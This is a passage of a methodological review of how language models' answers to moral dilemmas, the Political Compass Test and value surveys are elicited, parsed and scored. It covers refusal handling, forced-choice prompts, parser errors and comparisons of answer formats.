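| Divide by the four valid replies | 100% | 0% | not shown |

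The second row describes a model that is completely certain, with an entropy of zero, but that would most likely refuse to answer the dilemma.

The fallback value makes the score jump when a model gives no answers at all. A model that refuses nine times out of ten and answers once scores 100% for the action it named, but if it refuses all ten times, it scores 50% and looks completely undecided. Suppose a model always refuses in three of the six forms, and in the other three answers four times out of ten, always choosing action 1. It has answered 12 of 60 prompts. Three forms count as 0.5 and three as 1, so the average is 0.75, which is enough for what the paper calls a strong preference. The consistency is 0.69 and the average entropy is 0.5, so a model that behaved like this on every dilemma would pass as both consistent and certain.

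Refusals may also depend on which action the model would otherwise have chosen. If safety training makes a model decline whenever it would have written "I assist in suicide", all the remaining answers will be choices not to assist. One of Claude v1.3's refusals was "Your question prompts me to give an unethical answer", which suggests a similar effect, though a refusal doesn't show which action the model would have chosen.

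The effect on the published results depends on the refusal rates, which the paper gives for individual models only as charts. In the clear cases, only text-bison-001 tended to refuse, returning an empty reply to about 1% of queries. Invalid answers stayed below 1% for most models and were more common in small ones. In the ambiguous cases, invalid answers were around 1% for most models, but GPT-3.5 Turbo, text-bison-001 and three small models (bloomz-1b7, text-ada-001 and text-babbage-001) had relatively high refusal rates.

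Some of the small models' replies counted as refusals may not be refusals. In the clear cases, small models often began with "I cannot", which they had copied from the instruction not to say it, and then continued with random text. The researchers didn't count those replies as refusals. In the ambiguous cases, the researchers describe small models as commonly refusing with just "I cannot...", which could also be copied from the instruction.

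Dropping the non-answers probably changed little for most models. GPT-3.5 Turbo and text-bison-001 are harder to judge because they had high refusal rates and were among the seven models with clear preferences. Dropping their refusals could have made them look more certain, while the 0.5 fallback would have made them look less certain. The published dataset includes the models' responses, so other researchers could recompute the scores and report the share of refusals with them.

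*On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) rewrites some of MoralChoice's ambiguous dilemmas to change their context, and counts a decision as reversed when the preference crosses 0.5. Under the original fallback rule, a dilemma that a model refused every time would start at exactly 0.5, and a single valid answer after the rewrite could move it above or below that threshold.

### How a text parser goes wrong

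MoralChoice asks for very short answers, which are harder for a parser to misread than longer replies. The replies below are invented responses to the dilemma about the dying mother, where A means refusing to assist and B means assisting. The last three columns show what simple parsers would record if they took the first standalone option letter, the last one, or the letter after the last "Answer:".

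| Reply | A human reader | First letter | Last letter | Last "Answer:" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B would break the law, so A. | A | B | A | Invalid |
| A. Choosing B would break the law. | A | A | B | Invalid |
| Answer: A. But her suffering matters more. Answer: B. | B | A | B | B |
| Both A and B are defensible. | No choice | A | B | Invalid |
| Answer: A, I assist in suicide. | Unclear | A | A | A |
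| A decision like this depends on (reply cut off) | No choice | A | A | Invalid |

In the first two rows, the model names an option only to reject it, and whether the parser codes the reply correctly depends on where the rejected option appears. In the third, the model changes its answer. The fifth pairs one option's letter with the other option's text. In the last, the reply reaches its length limit before the model chooses anything, and the parser counts the word "A" as an answer. Searching for "Answer:" avoids most of these mistakes but misses two clear answers.

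*Right Answer, Wrong Score* (Molfese, Moroni and colleagues, 2025) compared human readings of multiple-choice answers with those of common parsers: text patterns, first-token scoring and language models that extract the answer. The traditional methods often underestimated the tested models' abilities because they gave no credit for correct answers in an unexpected format. The model-based extractors made systematic errors too, such as missing when a reply reversed itself or named several options. An extractor that always returns an option will therefore record a choice even where a human reader would see a contradiction.

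They also found that strict format instructions make the answer easier to extract, but that models reason better when they can write freely. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) uses a strict format with MoralChoice, asking for "A" or "B" and cutting the reply off after three tokens, partly to reduce invalid responses. This leaves no room for a model to weigh the two actions first, or to explain why it won't choose. *BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for finding flaws in multiple-choice tests, instead asks for a structured response that states the selected option.

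### Strict and tolerant parsers

Kim and Jung (2026), in *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, measured how much difference the parser makes for recent models. They used 1,118 mathematics questions from MMLU-Pro, an exam-style test with ten options per question. Each model answered the questions in their original form and again with the correct option removed and "ABSTAIN" allowed as an answer. They instructed the model to reason first and finish with "Answer:" and a label.

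Their strict parser accepts only that exact format. The robust parser also accepts small variations in the answer marker, but the label must still be a listed option or "ABSTAIN". If a reply contains several answers, Kim and Jung take the last, because a model may revise its reasoning, and they separately track replies with conflicting labels. The third parser, "stored", uses the label their software saved when it collected the reply. It gave the same results as the strict parser for all six models compared.

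| Model | Accuracy, robust | Accuracy, strict | Abstention, robust | Abstention, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 95.3% | 70.9% | 69.0% | 69.3% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 78.1% | 47.0% | 47.8% | 50.6% |
| GPT-5-nano | 94.1% | 94.1% | 81.1% | 81.1% |

GPT-5-nano, GPT-5-mini and two Gemini Flash models each got the same score with every parser, but GPT-4.1-mini did not. It was slightly more accurate than GPT-5-nano with the robust parser and 23 points less accurate with the strict one, so the choice of parser changed their ranking.

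The abstention rates moved much less, partly because unreadable replies count as wrong in the accuracy score but are excluded from the abstention rate. A stable abstention rate could mean either that few replies were excluded or that the excluded replies were like the rest.

Parsing can also change which questions enter an analysis. Kim and Jung calculated a second abstention rate using only questions that a model had answered correctly in all three original runs. For GPT-4.1-nano, this rate was 54.5% with the robust parser and 65.3% with the strict one. The strict parser recognised fewer correct answers, so its rate was based on a different set of questions.

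A correctly parsed label can still hide what the model wrote. When the correct option was removed from mathematics questions, the nine models tested still picked an option in 9.9% to 52.2% of readable answers, depending on the model, although they were instructed to abstain if no option was right. On one question, GPT-5-mini calculated a sum of 1.58198, noted that the closest remaining option was 1.618, and chose it. A model that finds both actions in a dilemma unacceptable might likewise name the less bad one, and the parser would record it as an ordinary preference.

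### What carries over to dilemmas

Molfese et al. and Kim and Jung tested questions with correct answers, so their figures don't measure how often a parser would misread opinions. Their findings do apply to whether a parser and a human reader agree on which option a reply chose, because that doesn't depend on whether the option is correct. A moral dilemma can produce a reversed, contradictory or truncated reply just as a mathematics question can. But human readers may agree with each other less often about dilemmas, because a hedged moral judgement is harder to classify than a number.

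Parsing errors are also harder to notice in a survey of values than on an exam. When a parser misses correct exam answers, accuracy falls, and an implausibly low score prompts someone to check the replies. A survey of values has no expected score. Suppose that in 100 replies, a model chooses to assist in the suicide 50 times and declines 50 times. It gives only the letter when it declines, but adds a justification to 30 of the replies in which it assists, and a strict parser rejects those 30. This leaves 50 replies that decline and 20 that assist, so an evenly split model appears to favour declining by 71% to 29%.

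Unreadable replies don't always distort the result. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) gave 20 moral dilemmas to several models, flagged 4.3% of its main trials as refusals and left them unscored. Refusals did not explain the largest yes–no biases, which appeared where less than 1% of replies were unusable. For Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, 118 of the 121 flagged replies engaged with the dilemma and objected only to putting a moral question on a numeric scale. Excluding them didn't change the bias estimates, but anyone who relied on the flags alone would have reported that the model refused to discuss the dilemmas.

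## The Political Compass Test with and without a forced choice

MoralChoice gave models two actions and told them to choose one. Most researchers who have used the Political Compass Test on language models have similarly added an instruction to pick one of the test's four options. Röttger and colleagues tested how much of the result comes from that instruction. They left it out, then added it at different strengths, reworded the question, and finally removed the four options.

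### How the test produces a position

The Political Compass Test has been online since 2001. It has 62 statements, each with four answer options and no neutral one. The statements cover personal social values (18), the economy (14), wider society (12), the respondent's country and the world (7), sex (6) and religion (5). The website converts the answers into two coordinates between −10 and +10. The economic axis goes from left (negative) to right (positive), and the social axis goes from libertarian (negative) to authoritarian (positive).

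The site doesn't publish its scoring formula. In *Navigating the digital spectrum*, Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) reconstructed it by submitting 372 random sets of answers and fitting a linear model to the coordinates the site returned. On 50 sets held out from the fit, the typical error was about 0.003 points.

| | Economic axis | Social axis |
|---|---|---|
| Statements that count | 18 | 43 |
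| Average effect of switching from one extreme option to the other | 1.11 points | 0.47 points |
| Standard deviation if someone answers at random | 2.0 points | 1.2 points |

The remaining statement, about monopolies, has no effect on either axis. Each economic statement has so much weight that a few changed answers can move a model a long way to the left or right.

### Ten models, with and without pressure

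In January 2024, Röttger and colleagues gave the test to three sizes of Llama 2, two versions of Mistral 7b, Zephyr (based on Mistral 7b), and two versions each of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The prompt asked for the model's opinion and listed the four options, but didn't tell the model to choose one.

They then added four forced-choice prompts of increasing strength. The two milder ones only gave instructions, such as to answer with the label alone. The two stronger ones also claimed that the user would suffer if the model didn't comply.

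| Model | Valid answers without a forced-choice prompt | Response to forced-choice prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7b v0.1 | 75.8% | 100% valid at every strength |
| Mistral 7b v0.2 | 71.0% | Complied most with the mildest |
| Llama 2 13b | 45.2% | Complied with instructions, stopped when the prompt mentioned harm |
| Llama 2 7b | 6.5% | Same as 13b |
| GPT-3.5, November 2023 version | 1.6% (one answer) | At least 80.6% valid |
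| GPT-3.5, June 2023 version | 0% | At least 80.6% valid, more with stronger prompts |
| Zephyr | 0% | Complied most with the mildest |
| GPT-4, both versions | 0% | Few or no valid answers at any strength |

Without a forced-choice prompt, Llama 2 70b fell between the two smaller versions, and it reacted to pressure as they did. Even the most compliant model gave no valid answer to about a quarter of the statements when it wasn't forced to choose, so a researcher who wants coordinates has to apply some pressure. But no single prompt suits every model, because a stronger one gets more answers from the older GPT-3.5 and fewer from Llama 2. Using the same prompt for both therefore doesn't put them under the same pressure.

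Refusals made up only 6% of the hand-coded sample of 100 invalid replies. That figure is uncertain because the two annotators disagreed on 18 labels, and in ten of those cases only one annotator saw a refusal, so the 6% depends heavily on how they settled those ten. The finding that a large share of the replies were two-sided is more reliable, and the test has no way to record such replies.

Röttger and colleagues argue that if a model takes sides only when forced to, the side it picks is poor evidence of its political values. One can object that a reluctant model may still have a political lean that a forced choice reveals. If so, its forced answers should stay the same when the question is reworded and match what it writes when given no options to pick from, and Röttger and colleagues tested both predictions.

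### The same question in ten wordings

The website can't calculate a position from missing answers, so they continued with the two models that gave the most valid ones, Mistral 7b v0.1 and the November version of GPT-3.5. They used the second-strongest forced-choice prompt throughout and changed only the opening question, which they worded in ten ways. These are the positions they report for each model's contrasting wordings:

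| Model | Opening question | Economic | Social |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7b v0.1 | "What is your perspective on…" | −3.6 | −5.2 |
| Mistral 7b v0.1 | "How do you perceive…" | −6.0 | −3.5 |
| GPT-3.5 | "How do you perceive…" | −1.5 | −1.9 |
| GPT-3.5 | "State your opinion on…" | −3.2 | −4.4 |

Each pair is about three points apart, which is further than Joe Biden was from Donald Trump on the website's chart for the 2020 election. Both models stayed in the left-libertarian quarter under all ten wordings, but the distance between them depended on the wording. With "perceive", Mistral was 4.5 points to the left of GPT-3.5. With each model's other wording, the gap was 0.4 points.

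The changes were concentrated in certain statements. GPT-3.5 both agreed and disagreed with 23 of the 62 statements, depending on how the prompt was worded, and Mistral did so with 14. For example, GPT-3.5 agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when asked for its "thoughts" but disagreed when asked for its "view".

### Taking away the options

The prompts in the open-ended test described ten situations in which someone might give an opinion, such as a debate, a podcast, a street interview or a newspaper commentary. The model had to write what it would say, and the GPT-4 judge classified the text. The prompts no longer listed answer options, but they still demanded a clear stance, so the test kept the forced choice.

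| Statements out of 62 | GPT-3.5 | Mistral 7b v0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly agreed with options, mostly disagreed in free text | 19 | 23 |
| Mostly disagreed with options, mostly agreed in free text | 0 | 0 |
| Contradictory answers across wordings, with options | 23 | 14 |
| Contradictory answers across prompts, in free text | 13 | 10 |

The free-text answers varied somewhat less between prompts than the closed ones, but contradicted them on 19 statements, about a third of the total. All 19 changes went in the same direction. If the statements were independent and each change were equally likely to go either way, the chance of this would be about 1 in 260,000, so random instability can't plausibly explain the pattern.

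Röttger and colleagues also report a political shift. Of the changes on the economic axis, 66.6% for GPT-3.5 and 70.0% for Mistral went from left to right. On the social axis, 84.6% and 69.2% went from authoritarian to libertarian. Given the totals of 19 and 23 changed statements, these percentages correspond to 4 of 6 economic and 11 of 13 social statements for GPT-3.5, and 7 of 10 and 9 of 13 for Mistral. The shifts are therefore based on few statements, with only six for GPT-3.5 on the economic axis.

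The shift may reflect a greater tendency to disagree rather than a change in political views. Every change went from agreement to disagreement, so its political direction depended entirely on how the test scores that statement. Disagreeing that "land shouldn't be a commodity to be bought and sold" counts as right-wing, and disagreeing that sex outside marriage is immoral counts as libertarian.

The free-text answers don't show how strongly a model agrees or disagrees, so they can't be placed on the compass directly, but the average weights from Debevc and colleagues give a rough idea of how far the models would move. If every changed answer had gone from one extreme option to the other, GPT-3.5 would have moved about 2.2 points to the right and 4.2 towards libertarian, and Mistral 4.4 and 2.4. Changes between the two middle options would have smaller effects, but even half of these shifts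 would be large compared with the differences between models that Political Compass studies report.

### A tendency to agree, or to disagree

One explanation for the one-way pattern is acquiescence, the tendency to agree with a statement whatever its content. A model that must choose one of four labels might pick "agree" when it has no clear leaning, but reach a different position when it writes out an argument. *Framing the Narrative* (2026), a study of how question wording affects models' political answers, notes that its five-point agreement scale may be prone to acquiescence and adds open-text answers partly for that reason.

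But the same pattern would appear if the models tended to disagree in free text. Of the 200 free-text replies that Röttger and colleagues labelled by hand, 158 disagreed with the statement and 32 agreed. Many of the test's statements are sweeping, which may make them easier to argue against when a model is told to take a clear stance in a debate or an opinion column. Other differences between the two conditions, besides the list of options, could also have contributed. The free-text prompts added an imagined audience and dropped the claim that the user would suffer, and the replies needed a judge model instead of string matching.

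Reversed statements could separate the two explanations. Given both "the rich are too highly taxed" and "the rich are taxed too little", a model that tends to agree in closed formats would agree with both when it had to pick a label, while a model that tends to disagree in free text would write against both. An earlier experiment tested only the closed format, giving GPT-3.5 a version of the test with negated statements. According to Röttger and colleagues, the model looked much more centrist than on the original but stayed in the left-libertarian quadrant, so the direction of the wording explained only part of its position.

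Shuffling the options cancels out a preference for the first option or a particular letter, but it does not replace reversing the statements. Debevc and colleagues point out that a model that always agrees can still end up near an edge of the compass, because "agree" means the same thing wherever it appears in the list. They also warn against reading a position near the centre as moderation. The smallest models they tested landed there, possibly because their answers had little to do with the statements.

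The comparison between closed and open answers is also limited to two models from 2023, which Röttger and colleagues chose because they gave the most valid answers. Models that pick a label so readily may also be unusually likely to agree. GPT-4 couldn't be included because it almost never picked a label.

### A study that found more consistency

In *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024) reached a more favourable conclusion, finding large models relatively consistent across paraphrases, translations, related questions on one topic, and multiple-choice and open-ended versions of the same question. Their experiment differed from the Political Compass one in almost every respect.

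| | Röttger and colleagues | Moore and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Items | 62 statements from a public test | About 8,000 questions generated with GPT-4, including paraphrases and translations |
| Models compared across formats | GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7b | GPT-4o and open models with 34 to 70 billion parameters |
| Closed answers | Written label | First-token probabilities |
| Open-ended task | Give an opinion and take a clear stance | Give arguments about the question in one paragraph |
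| Judge model's choices | Agree, disagree, neither | Usually only the two sides |
| Result | Number of statements whose majority answer changed | Average distance between answers |

The two open-ended tasks forced a choice at different stages. Röttger and colleagues made the model take a side but let the judge answer "neither". Moore and colleagues let the model argue both sides, then asked a judge, Llama 3 70b, which answer the paragraph was biased towards. The judge has to pick a side even when the paragraph is balanced, perhaps based on the order of the arguments. GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus mostly agreed with Llama 3's labels, with a median kappa of about 0.7, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that all three language models may miss the same things.

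"Relatively consistent" is also hard to interpret without a reference point. The study measured inconsistency as a distance that is zero when a model's answers are identical and about 0.46 when they are as contradictory as two options allow. On related questions within a topic, Llama 3 70b averaged 0.19 and a group of 84 people averaged 0.29. The human figure is probably too high, because people could answer only yes or no, while the models' probabilities could also reflect small changes. More importantly, people took only the multiple-choice version, so nobody knows how consistent they would have been between formats.

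An average distance doesn't show direction either. If a third of the answers changed from "yes" to "no", the average would be the same as if half of those changes had gone the other way. A one-way pattern like the one on the Political Compass could therefore go unnoticed. Moore and colleagues found a significant bias towards "yes", but it had little effect on their consistency scores, as expected, because a model that leans towards "yes" in both formats gives consistent answers.

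Some of the disagreement between the studies probably comes from differences in the models they tested. Moore and colleagues suggest that greater size may reduce some of the instability seen in smaller models. They also excluded models that struggled with multiple-choice questions and checked that the rest assigned most of the first-token probability to the option letters, so refusals were much less of a problem from the start. They included Llama 2 70b, which had given valid written answers to fewer than half of the Political Compass statements when Röttger and colleagues didn't force it to choose.

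The two results are compatible if larger models are steadier but still lean towards agreement. Testing this would require counting the changes in each direction on the larger models, with a judge that can answer "neither".

### Newer models, mostly the same format

Researchers still use the closed test, and they keep getting a left-libertarian result. Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, gave it to 26 models and placed 96.3% of them in the left-libertarian quadrant. The exact count is unclear, because 96.3% matches 26 out of 27 models and the paper's chart shows 33. All eight models in *The Hidden Bias* leaned left, as did all six in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026). In the latter study, however, the models' answers shifted considerably when the prompt identified the asker as a conservative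 Republican, even though the questions and options were the same.

Scale is one reason for keeping the forced-choice format. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) collected millions of responses from models playing different personas, and calls open-ended answers computationally impractical at that scale. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025) extended the method of Röttger and colleagues to the test's official versions in 14 languages. It acknowledges the test's limitations but notes that researchers use it widely.

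Sakhawat and colleagues directly challenge the finding about wording. They gave seven models ten prompts derived from those of Röttger and colleagues and calculated how much of the variation in scores came from the model and how much from the prompt. Their measure is

$$\eta^2 = \frac{SS_{\text{factor}}}{SS_{\text{total}}}$$

where $SS_{\text{total}}$ is the sum of the squared deviations from the overall average and $SS_{\text{factor}}$ is the part that one factor explains. On the economic axis, the model explained 96.9% and the prompt 0.5%. On the social axis, the figures were 94.8% and 0.6%.

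These shares depend on how different the models are. Suppose the seven models' economic positions had a standard deviation of 3 points. All other sources of variation combined would then have a standard deviation of about half a point, and the two most extreme of ten wordings would typically give positions about 1.6 points apart. That is less than the 2.4 points between Mistral's two economic positions in the table above, but still enough to reorder models that are close together. The prompt's share also includes only shifts common to all the models. If a wording moves one model left and another right, that effect is counted in the unexplained remainder, which is 2.6% here.

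So small changes in wording seem fairly unlikely to change the ranking of dissimilar models, at least in this sample. But Sakhawat and colleagues mapped every response to one of the test's options, so their result doesn't show what the models would have written without those options.

Studies that vary more than the opening question find larger effects. Debevc and colleagues tested eight Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 models in 300 combinations of language, instructions, answer format, option order and other features. Most models leaned left-libertarian on average, but instructions, language and answer format significantly affected their coordinates. Kamal, Prakash and colleagues found in *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* that the standard generation settings made little difference, while the phrasing of the prompt and further training could change the scores significantly.

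Later studies, like the original experiment, found that open and closed answers differ. In *LLM Tropes*, Wright, Arora and colleagues (2024) collected about 156,000 responses to the 62 statements from six models under 420 prompt variations, and found disparities between the two kinds of answer. They also found models repeating similar justifications even when their stances differed. Debevc and colleagues tried two intermediate formats in English, in which the model wrote out its reasoning or a free reply before an option was selected. Both formats systematically changed the coordinates. This is the closest to a repeat of the original experiment on recent models, but each answer is still recorded as one of the four options, so a model that stays neutral can't be recorded as neutral.

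### From statements to ballots

Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, kept the closed format but changed the questions. He first gave 66 models the questionnaire from Smartvote, a Swiss website that matches voters with candidates, and compared their answers with those of 184 members of parliament. He then gave nine leading models the official summaries of 48 referendums and told them to answer only yes or no. Eight of the nine gave enough answers to analyse.

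A model's position on the Smartvote questionnaire didn't predict how it voted on the referendums. On Smartvote, those eight models agreed most with the left, and the average rank correlation between a party's place from left to right and a model's agreement with it was −0.77. On the referendums, the correlation was +0.34, and five of the eight models agreed most with Die Mitte, a centrist party.

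Grok 4.20 voted no in 45 of the 48 referendums and Mistral Large in 40, both at similar rates for progressive and conservative proposals. The other six models had no significant tendency either way. A tendency to vote no is the reverse of acquiescence, but like acquiescence it skewed the models' apparent politics. Left-wing parties in Switzerland recommend change more often, so a model that rejects most proposals looks less left-wing regardless of its views on them. Mistral Large's tendency also depended on the language. It voted yes in 17% of the referendums in German, while in Romansh it refused to answer 42% of the time and voted yes in 82% of the referendums it did answer.

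Barmettler's comparison covers only eight models. Smartvote also has four options while the ballots had two, and he accepts that he can't fully separate the effect of the scale from a real change in behaviour. Still, researchers can't assume that a tendency to say yes on one questionnaire carries over to another, so they need to measure it on the questions they use.

Such comparisons also include only the models that answer. In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) found that two small open models refused far less often when they had to reply with a letter than when they answered the same questions freely. But a restrictive format doesn't prevent refusals in every model. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 98% of Barmettler's ballots when given only the short German summary, and 13% when given the full text with arguments for and against. Barmettler had planned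 to use the short summaries for his main analysis, so he left out Gemini, the ninth model.

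## Eight ways to get a closed answer, tested against human survey data

Political Compass statements have no correct answers to check against, so when two formats give different results, the test can't show which one to use. In *Survey Response Generation*, Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues (2025) tested eight methods of collecting answers on a task that can be checked. Models read a short description of a real person and predicted how that person had answered a survey. The researchers compared each method's predictions with the actual answers.

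### One voter, eight methods

One of the questions was how a person voted in the 2016 US presidential election, with the options Clinton, Trump and non-voter. The prompt told the model to act as a political scientist predicting the response. It then gave the voter's race, ideology, party, age, state and other details in the first person, and ended with "In the 2016 presidential election, I voted for". The invented outputs below show what the eight methods might return for a politically independent man from Ohio.

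| Method | What the model produces | What the researchers record |
|---|---|---|
| First-token probabilities | 3% for tokens that begin "Trump", 2% for "Clinton", most of the rest for "Based" | Trump 60%, Clinton 40%, non-voter missing |
| First-token restricted | The same, with all tokens blocked except those that begin an option | Trump 58%, Clinton 39%, non-voter 3% |
| Answer prefix | Probabilities for the token after "My answer is" | Trump 70%, Clinton 25%, non-voter 5% |
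| Restricted choice | One option in a fixed format | Trump |
| Restricted reasoning | A few sentences of reasoning, then one option | Trump |
| Verbalised distribution | A written probability for each option | Trump 55%, Clinton 35%, non-voter 10% |
| Open-ended classification | A free paragraph, which the same model then assigns to an option | Trump |
| Open-ended distribution | The same paragraph, which the model then turns into probabilities | Trump 65%, Clinton 25%, non-voter 10% |

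The first three methods read token probabilities. In the first row, "non-voter" is missing because it was not among the few tokens the service returned. Blocking every token that doesn't begin an option solves this problem. The answer prefix is for chat models that start their response with something other than the answer.

The next three methods use software to block any token that would break the format, so the reply has to contain either a valid option or a probability for each option.

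In the last two methods, the model first writes freely, without seeing the list of options. A second prompt then asks whether the text expresses a preference for exactly one option and, if so, which. But this second step accepts only the survey's own options, so a paragraph that expresses no preference is still recorded as a choice of one of them.

### Four surveys and 32 million answers

The researchers used four surveys. Three covered voting in the US in 2016 (4,270 people), Germany in 2017 (1,976) and Germany in 2025 (6,771). The fourth was a 2021 Pew poll, from which they took seven questions on social and cultural change and a random sample of 500 people. They included the 2025 election because the earlier results might have been in the models' training data.

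The ten open-weight models had between 1 and 70 billion parameters and came from the Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Qwen 3 families. Two Qwen models count twice, once with reasoning on and once with it off. Each question came in four versions, with the options written out or labelled with letters, and in the original or reversed order. Repeated runs at different temperatures brought the total to 32 million simulated answers.

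To score the predictions for individuals, the researchers used the F1 score, which they calculated for each option and then averaged:

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

Here $TP$ counts the people for whom the model correctly predicted the option, $FP$ those for whom it wrongly predicted the option, and $FN$ those who chose the option when the model predicted another. The average gives every option the same weight. If 50 of 100 people voted for Clinton, 40 voted for Trump and 10 did not vote, a model that always predicts Clinton is right half the time. Its F1 is 0.67 for Clinton and zero for the other two options, so its average F1 is 0.22. Equal weighting matters most in the German surveys, which had nine or ten options, several of them small parties.

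On both German surveys, F1 differed by more than 0.35 between setups, even among those that did better than a random shuffle of the human answers. These setups also differed in model size, option format and temperature, so the method alone doesn't account for the whole gap. A regression that controls for the model and the option format gives the effect of each method relative to first-token probabilities:

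| Method | US vote 2016 | German vote 2017 | German vote 2025 | US attitudes 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-token restricted | +0.08 | +0.05 | +0.07* | −0.03 |
| Answer prefix | +0.01* | +0.07 | +0.06* | −0.02 |
| Restricted choice | +0.15 | +0.24 | +0.22 | +0.02* |
| Restricted reasoning | +0.14 | +0.22 | +0.20 | +0.05 |
| Verbalised distribution | +0.12 | +0.23 | +0.22 | +0.01* |
| Open-ended classification | +0.13 | +0.22 | +0.18 | +0.04 |
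| Open-ended distribution | +0.11 | +0.21 | +0.18 | +0.02 |

Asterisks mark differences that were not statistically significant.

On the German surveys, switching from first-token probabilities to restricted choice helped about as much as replacing the 8-billion-parameter Llama with the 70-billion one, which added 0.22 and 0.21. On the attitude questions, the method mattered much less.

Some of the advantage comes from a coding rule. Ahnert and colleagues counted invalid answers as wrong, and the token-probability methods produced more of them, especially with reasoning models. This rule is fair for a prediction task, where a missing prediction is useless, but it means the F1 scores combine how well a method predicts with how often it gives a valid answer.

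Extra reasoning didn't reliably help. Restricted reasoning did better than restricted choice on the attitude questions but worse on all three elections. The two Qwen models also didn't consistently improve with reasoning turned on. The open-ended methods came close to restricted choice but took far more computing time, often by orders of magnitude.

### The same answer in four formats

The researchers also checked whether a model made the same prediction for the same person in all four versions of a question. They measured this with Fleiss's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

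$$\kappa = \frac{\bar P - \bar P_e}{1 - \bar P_e}$$

$\bar P$ is the share of pairs of versions that give the same answer, and $\bar P_e$ is the share expected by chance, given how often each option occurs overall. If a model's predictions split 50%, 40% and 10% between three options, chance agreement is 0.25 + 0.16 + 0.01 = 0.42. A kappa of 0.74 then means 85% of pairs agree, and a kappa of 0.27 means 58% do.

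| Method, steadiest first | 32–70 billion parameters | 7–8 billion | 1–3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended classification | 0.76 | 0.54 | 0.20 |
| Restricted choice | 0.74 | 0.49 | 0.18 |
| Restricted reasoning | 0.69 | 0.48 | 0.15 |
| Open-ended distribution | 0.69 | 0.45 | 0.14 |
| Verbalised distribution | 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.07 |
| First-token restricted | 0.53 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| Answer prefix | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.11 |
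| First-token probabilities | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.34 |

Larger models were much steadier with most methods, but first-token probabilities didn't improve with size. The table leaves out runs with more than 10% invalid answers, so its cells don't all cover the same runs. This might explain why the smallest models seem to do best with first-token probabilities.

Perfect agreement isn't necessarily the goal. The surveys include a strong Democrat from California who voted for Trump, which no description that short could have predicted. A method that gives one firm answer for everyone with the same description can get most individuals right and still misrepresent the group. Suppose 70 of 100 people with identical descriptions voted for Trump and 30 for Clinton. Restricted choice would return Trump 100 times, while a good verbalised distribution would return 70% Trump and 30% Clinton, which matches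 the group and still gives Trump as the best guess for each person.

Ahnert and colleagues therefore also compared the predicted and actual answers of groups, such as women or the residents of one state. The verbalised distribution did best overall, although the open-ended distribution did slightly better on the 2025 German election. For the 2016 US election, no method was significantly better than first-token probabilities, and three were significantly worse. The researchers again excluded runs with more than 10% invalid answers from this comparison, which removed some of the token methods' worst results.

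### Predicting people and describing a model

Ahnert and colleagues advise against token probabilities and suggest trying the restricted methods first. They limit this advice to simulating people and write that it "remains to be demonstrated" whether their results hold for studies of the models themselves.

There are good reasons to doubt that a method that predicts human survey answers well is also a good way to measure a model's own views. When a model predicts that a strong Democrat voted for Clinton, the prediction reflects information about American voters, not the model's own leanings. If researchers asked the same model whom it would vote for, it might decline to answer. Restricted choice would still return a name because it allows no other output, and no election record could show whether that name was right. Forcing a choice makes the method good at prediction, but here it would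 hide the refusal that users might see when they ask the question normally.

The kappa results may carry over better to questions about a model's own opinion, since they don't depend on human answers. But the agreement of 0.74 could be lower for those questions, because they don't include a description such as "strong Democrat", which practically determines the prediction.

*GYROval*, a benchmark of cultural values (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026), cites another comparison of scoring methods, in which ten models answered the World Values Survey. The most robust method was comparing the probabilities of whole answers, which Ahnert and colleagues didn't test.

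### Matching a country without the options

Many studies use human data for another purpose. They ask how closely a model's answers match those of a country's population and call the result cultural alignment. Kabir, Abrar and Ananiadou (2025), in *Break the Checkbox*, tested whether this match depends on the response format. They gave five models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, ten questions from the World Values Survey in four formats:

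- the original scale
- the scale reversed
- a statement with the instruction to take a clear stance
- a statement with the invitation "Feel free to express yourself"

GPT-4o mapped the free-text replies onto the survey's scales. It agreed with a manual check of 200 replies 95.7% of the time.

The prompts also told the model to imagine being a married, highly educated, upper-middle-class man of 52 from Berlin, Dhaka or New York. The answers are therefore somewhere between a model's own views and the simulations of Ahnert and colleagues. One of the two scores gives partial credit for near misses. On a scale with $q$ options, an answer $y'$ scores

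$$1 - \frac{|y' - y|}{q - 1}$$

where $y$ is the country's answer. Kabir and colleagues conclude that alignment is stronger when the format is less constrained. Averaged over the five models, their scores for English prompts are as follows:

| Country | Original scale | Reversed scale | Clear stance | Free expression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 69.2% | 70.9% | 60.4% | 72.4% |
| Bangladesh | 72.8% | 72.9% | 77.6% | 71.6% |
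| USA | 58.6% | 55.1% | 68.8% | 66.8% |

Only the American results clearly favour both open formats. For Germany, the instruction to take a clear stance gave the worst match. An open format matched best in 10 of the 15 combinations of model and country, but two of the four formats were open, so chance alone would give seven or eight. The results for Bengali prompts are harder to use because, in the published table, three of the four Bengali scores for every model are identical to English scores one column to the left, which looks like a copying error.

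The open formats also changed the wording of the questions. "How justifiable do you think abortion is?" on a ten-point scale became a request for an opinion on "Abortion is always justifiable". A moderate supporter of abortion rights might choose 7 on the scale and still argue against "always". The wording changed even more in the study's second questionnaire, on work and social life, where a question about the importance of pleasant colleagues became a claim about what matters to "the Germans". So the experiment can't separate the effect of removing the options from the effect of rewording the items.

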